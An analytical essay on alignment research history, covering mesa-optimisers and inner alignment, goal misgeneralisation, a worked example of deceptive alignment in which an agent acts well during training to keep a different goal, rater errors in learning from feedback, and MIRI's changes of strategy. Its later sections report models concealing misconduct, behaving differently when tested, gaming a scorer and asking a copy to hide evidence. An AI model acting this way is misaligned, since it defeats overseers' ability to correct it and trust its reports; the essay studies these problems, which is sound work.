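*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. A training program is an optimiser because it searches for good settings of a neural network. The network it produces usually isn't one, but it could be if it had learned to compare plans before acting. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective.

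The mesa-objective can differ from the objective function as follows:

1. The training program adjusts the network in whatever direction improves its score on the objective function.
2. If the tasks vary a great deal, a network that searches for a plan in each one may score better than a network that has only learned fixed rules.
3. To compare plans, the network needs a standard. Nobody writes this standard, and training affects it only indirectly, through the behaviour it leads to.
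4. Many standards lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks, so they all earn the same score.
5. After training, the network acts on the standard it has. In a situation where that standard and the objective function disagree, it competently does the wrong thing.

Hubinger and colleagues support the second step with a small model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidate policies. Training supplies P bits in total and has to spread them over N kinds of task that have nothing in common. Building a network that can supply x bits of its own on each task costs f(x). Each task then gets

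(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a network that can supply 10 bits by searching takes 300 of them to build, leaving 700 to divide among the tasks. With ten kinds of task, fixed rules get 100 bits per task and the searching network gets 70 + 10 = 80. With a hundred kinds, the rules get 10 and the searching network gets 7 + 10 = 17. They admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it explains why they expect search to appear in systems that have to cope with the variety of the real world.

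Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the third step with evolution, which selects organisms roughly by how well they spread their genes. It produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain, and who sometimes decide not to have children. These substitute goals save effort. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Training may favour substitute goals for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy, and they do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

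Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would get identical scores, however many of these mazes they complete. If researchers then move the trained agent to mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may still find the doors, or it may navigate just as well to the red objects.

### Right objective, right feedback, wrong goal

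*Concrete Problems* sorts failures by whether the fault lies in the objective, in the difficulty of checking it, or in the learning. The red-seeking agent had the right objective, because its designers wanted it to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so. The feedback was easy to provide and always correct. By this scheme the fault lies in the learning, and the training data were indeed poor. Distributional shift is therefore the closest of the paper's five problems, and Hubinger and colleagues describe inner alignment as a robustness problem.

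But Amodei and colleagues define this last category as cases where the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. The red-seeking agent may know exactly which objects are doors and still seek red. Better beliefs could make some systems behave worse. In another of Hubinger's examples, a cleaning robot's goal is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, but stops cleaning well once it learns that the dirt still exists.

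The remedy for distributional shift, which is to have the system detect unfamiliar inputs and ask for help, doesn't quite fit either. It works if the system is unsure what to do, but a system that can navigate the new mazes and is heading for a red object isn't unsure, so nothing triggers a request for help.

MIRI's machine-learning agenda did not separate the objective a system is trained on from the one it learns to pursue either. Taylor and colleagues define a system that "has goals" as one that is optimising some objective function, and most of their topics concern which function to give it. Hubinger and colleagues call that question "outer alignment", the problem of closing the gap between the objective function and what the designers intended. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the objective function and the mesa-objective, which is the objective a learned optimiser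 pursues. By this division, a perfect solution to reward hacking would leave inner alignment unsolved. *Concrete Problems* came closest to discussing inner alignment in a footnote about sub-agents that might not serve the agent above them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) contains arguments but no experiments. It stated that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that researchers could not easily tell whether a given network was searching, partly because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser. Later researchers avoided this difficulty by studying "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, whatever its internal workings.

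In the best-known experiment, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles. This is good evidence that an agent trained with a correct reward can learn the wrong goal. It provides little evidence about mesa-optimisers, since an agent can learn to run right without comparing plans.

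Moving the coin around during training easily prevents this particular failure, but somebody first has to realise that the coin's position matters. Hubinger and colleagues consider training on situations chosen to expose every wrong goal that is simpler than the right one. If simplicity means the length of a goal's description in bits, there are about a thousand descriptions shorter than 10 bits and about a billion shorter than 30. They conclude that exposing every simpler goal would be very difficult for a complicated objective, though not impossible.

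### Deception, in theory and in trained models

Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 against correcting a reinforcement learner by punishing it whenever it tried to seize control of its reward. They thought this would only give it a reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it had a decisive advantage over them. A penalty for deception would not help either, because the system would look for conduct that the definition of deception did not cover. Taylor and colleagues argued more briefly in 2016 that a learner has a reason to hide a faulty objective if it knows its programmers would repair the fault. On this subject, *Concrete Problems* says only that a capable agent might see through a trip wire and do something less obvious instead.

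In MIRI's version, the trouble starts with a mistake in the objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it could also start with a correct objective, if training produces a system whose own goal is different. They call the result "deceptive alignment" and illustrate it with an agent on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the agent for going to corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two of its five runs are training. If the agent goes to B in either, the training program permanently changes its goal to reaching A.

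If the agent goes to B in the first run, the training program changes it, and it gets there only once in five runs. If it behaves perfectly by going to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. Even an agent that can't tell the training runs from the others has some reason to mix its behaviour. If it goes to B with a probability of about 0.6 in each run until the training program changes it, it gets there about 1.13 times on average, slightly more than the one visit it gets by going straight to B.

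A system would behave like this only if three conditions held. It must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. If all three hold, training puts little pressure on the system's real goal, because the system already does what the objective rewards. Good results therefore give almost no evidence of what that goal is.

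Amodei and colleagues had proposed a defence relevant to the second condition. In "adversarial blinding", engineers train an agent so that it can't learn how its reward is produced. MIRI's standard rules this out because the protection depends on the agent not knowing something it could discover. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such information could easily leak, as when an agent that forecasts technology share prices receives data about current AI methods and might work out from them how it was made.

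Trained models now show some of the ingredients. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Training against such actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%, and the study found evidence that this awareness itself makes covert actions rarer. A low rate in tests may therefore understate the rate in use, a weakness that Amodei and colleagues had worried about in trip wires.

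The evidence from 2026 is more dramatic but not clearly of the same kind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasoned in detail about how a scorer would judge them, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Both cases fit the second of Hubinger's conditions. Nobody has shown that either model had a goal that lasted across rounds of training, or that it had behaved well earlier to protect such a goal. Models have concealed misconduct from overseers, but deceptive alignment in the full sense remains a hypothesis.

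### An agent inside the world it reasons about

The standard theory of learning agents separates the agent from its environment. In a model Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, the environment shows the agent 0s and 1s, one at a time, and the agent predicts what comes next. The environment could be any process a computer can carry out, and simpler processes count as more likely. The agent's score depends on its predictions.

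Soares and Fallenstein explain why this fails for a real machine, which is a physical part of the world it is learning about. It should consider only worlds that contain a machine running its program, but nobody knows how to describe that set in general or rank its members by simplicity. Choosing actions raises another problem. Suppose a deterministic program is going to move its knight. To find out whether moving the bishop would be better, it has to consider a world in which the same program moves the bishop, and no such world exists. People often reason about such alternatives, but nobody has a theory of exactly how to do it.

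Another difficulty is that a goal defined in one model of the world may be hard to apply in another. To avoid rewarding an agent for fooling its sensors, as in the sandwich example, a designer could score the state of the world itself, such as how much diamond it contains, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. But if the agent later replaces its atomic model of physics with a quantum one that has no simple atoms, there must be some way to identify diamond in the new model.

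MIRI later grouped these problems under the name "embedded agency". It considered them prior to the rest because the other problems use ideas such as "goal", "action" and "environment", which stop making sense when the agent is part of its world. In a post on MIRI's strategy, Nate Soares (2018) says the aim was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense, and was never to derive a design for a safe system directly. As an example, he recalls being puzzled at ten that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondering what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but a student today can learn the answer because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts. Soares thought people understood "optimisation" and "aiming" a system at a task about as well as mathematicians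 understood infinity in 1700.

Amodei and colleagues noticed part of this problem and called it environmental embedding, meaning that whatever computes the reward is also part of the agent's world. GPT-5.6 Sol's discovery of an answer in hidden source code fits that description.

Current failures that depend on the missing theory are much harder to find. Engineers can describe what GPT-5.6 Sol did, and try to prevent it by isolating the marking program, without knowing how an agent should assign probabilities to worlds that contain the agent itself. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents running largely the same model acted together, but they were sending each other messages, so ordinary cause and effect is enough to explain their cooperation. MIRI had studied a different case, in which exact copies must decide how to treat each other when neither can affect the other's choice.

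Inner alignment is the best case for the theory. MIRI's description of embedded agency includes the risk that a reasoning system's parts will work against each other, and MIRI supported the research behind Hubinger's paper. Before that paper came out, Soares warned in the 2018 post that a system trained hard for one target may end up with different targets inside. This way of thinking therefore led somebody to an important problem early, but there is still no direct evidence for MIRI's stronger claim that the other problems can't be solved until the foundations are in place.

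### What experiments found in human judgement

MIRI's agendas acknowledge human error. Taylor and colleagues say that people are often irrational, ill-informed and incompetent, and that methods which infer goals from behaviour have to allow for this. But neither agenda identifies the errors people make when they judge a machine's work, or explains how those errors affect a machine trained on the judgments.

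Random mistakes by raters do less damage to a learned reward than systematic ones. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time. If they otherwise always pick the better of two clips, it still wins 95% of comparisons. If raters instead compare a correct but hesitant answer with a confident wrong one, and choose the wrong one 60% of the time, the error is systematic. Under the paper's formula, the reward predictor then assigns the wrong answer a higher reward, by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Collecting ten times as many comparisons makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error, and reinforcement learning then produces more confident wrong answers.

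The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera was an error of this type, because every evaluator saw the scene from the same misleading angle. The endless rally in Pong had a different cause, the timing of the feedback. The agent exploited a flaw in a reward function that was no longer being updated. *Concrete Problems* had come close to predicting this a year earlier. It suggested that engineers could defend against reward hacking by training a reward function in advance and then freezing it, so that the agent couldn't interfere with it. But it noted that they couldn't improve the reward function later, which might create new vulnerabilities.

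A theorist could have worked out on paper that systematic errors are worse than random ones, but would have found it much harder to guess which errors would appear or how easily people could correct some of them. The demand for experiments was most useful on problems like these, whose details depend on how people and networks behave.

### The objection from easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argued in a December 2024 postmortem on the field that most of its members were looking for their keys under the streetlight instead of where they had dropped them. On his account, this can happen without laziness or bad faith, because newcomers try the central problems, get nowhere, and move to work where they can show progress. They get the jobs and grants, and the next newcomers learn from them what alignment research looks like.

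Soares had made a related complaint in 2022, when he reviewed a number of other researchers' plans and argued that nearly all of them avoided the hard part. He expected a system's abilities to extend to new areas much more readily than its good behaviour would, so methods that work on weaker systems would fail just when they were needed.

Some of the field's history fits Wentworth's description. In 2016, researchers chose problems that sceptical colleagues would accept, and recently they have used automated researchers on problems that come with a score.

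The main reply is that experiments later exposed the problems that theory had named. Langosco's agent pursued a goal that had earned the same reward in training as the intended one. Tests on commercial models found concealment, and found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Theorists had given reasons to expect such behaviour but could not say how common it would be, in which systems it would appear, or whether training would reduce it. An engineer deciding whether to release a model needs to know all of that. Experimenters also encountered some of these problems without accepting MIRI's theory, because the models they were studying had become capable enough to have them.

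This reply is a stronger answer to the claim that experiments can't reach the hard problems than to Wentworth's claim about where most people's effort goes, since a field can have a few successes while spending most of its time elsewhere. Another weakness of the reply is that researchers catch deception mainly in models that are bad at it. If training cuts covert actions to 0.4% in tests that the model can increasingly recognise, researchers can't tell from the experiment alone whether the problem is nearly solved or has become harder to detect.

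One difficulty with Wentworth's argument is that researchers who leave tractable problems for harder ones may find nothing and have no way of telling how close they are. A problem can resist progress because it is deep or because nobody has stated it properly, and the people working on it can't easily tell which. Taylor came to suspect that nobody had properly stated the problem of environmental goals. MIRI had tried this approach of working on the harder problems for longer than any other organisation, so its later record is some evidence about how well the approach works.

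### MIRI changes course twice

In the 2018 post, Soares described new lines of research that MIRI had begun the year before, alongside agent foundations. They relied more on engineers, and staff wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about reasoning and optimisation. One aim was to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small adjustments, with a method that was transparent from the start. Soares did not expect the result to compete with existing methods at classifying pictures of cats. He thought that even major progress in making current systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. Christiano had tried to answer that claim in 2016.

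MIRI also stopped publishing its research by default and said it would not release the technical details of the new work soon. This worsened the difficulty Open Philanthropy had met in 2016, when outsiders struggled to judge MIRI's results even though they could read them. Soares himself wrote that the case for the new work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

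By December 2020 he had concluded that the effort had "largely failed", a judgement that MIRI (2024) repeated in a strategy update by its new chief executive. MIRI now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. It thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and said that most of the field was either working on questions unrelated to the central difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. The public reaction to ChatGPT had persuaded MIRI that governments might act. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in late 2023 its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

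The update doesn't quite support treating all this as a verdict on agent foundations, though many people apparently did. When Soares said that research had largely failed, he was referring to the engineering effort that began in 2017. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, although MIRI didn't try to expand it, and MIRI said that it would continue to invest in technical alignment research. But MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that presumably applied to agent foundations, its own oldest programme, as well.

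Some defenders of the theory blame MIRI and not the approach. They say MIRI paid too little attention to established work in learning theory and control theory, and that its extreme pessimism discouraged people who might have continued. One reader of the 2024 update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and that is a small sample for concluding that it can't be solved. The same reader compared the situation to late nineteenth-century physics, when researchers spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted.

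A MIRI staff member also dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning. She wanted it to hire more people for experimental work and to help write safety standards. She thought regulators and the companies' decision-makers were more likely to respond to technical arguments backed by evidence than to philosophical ones.
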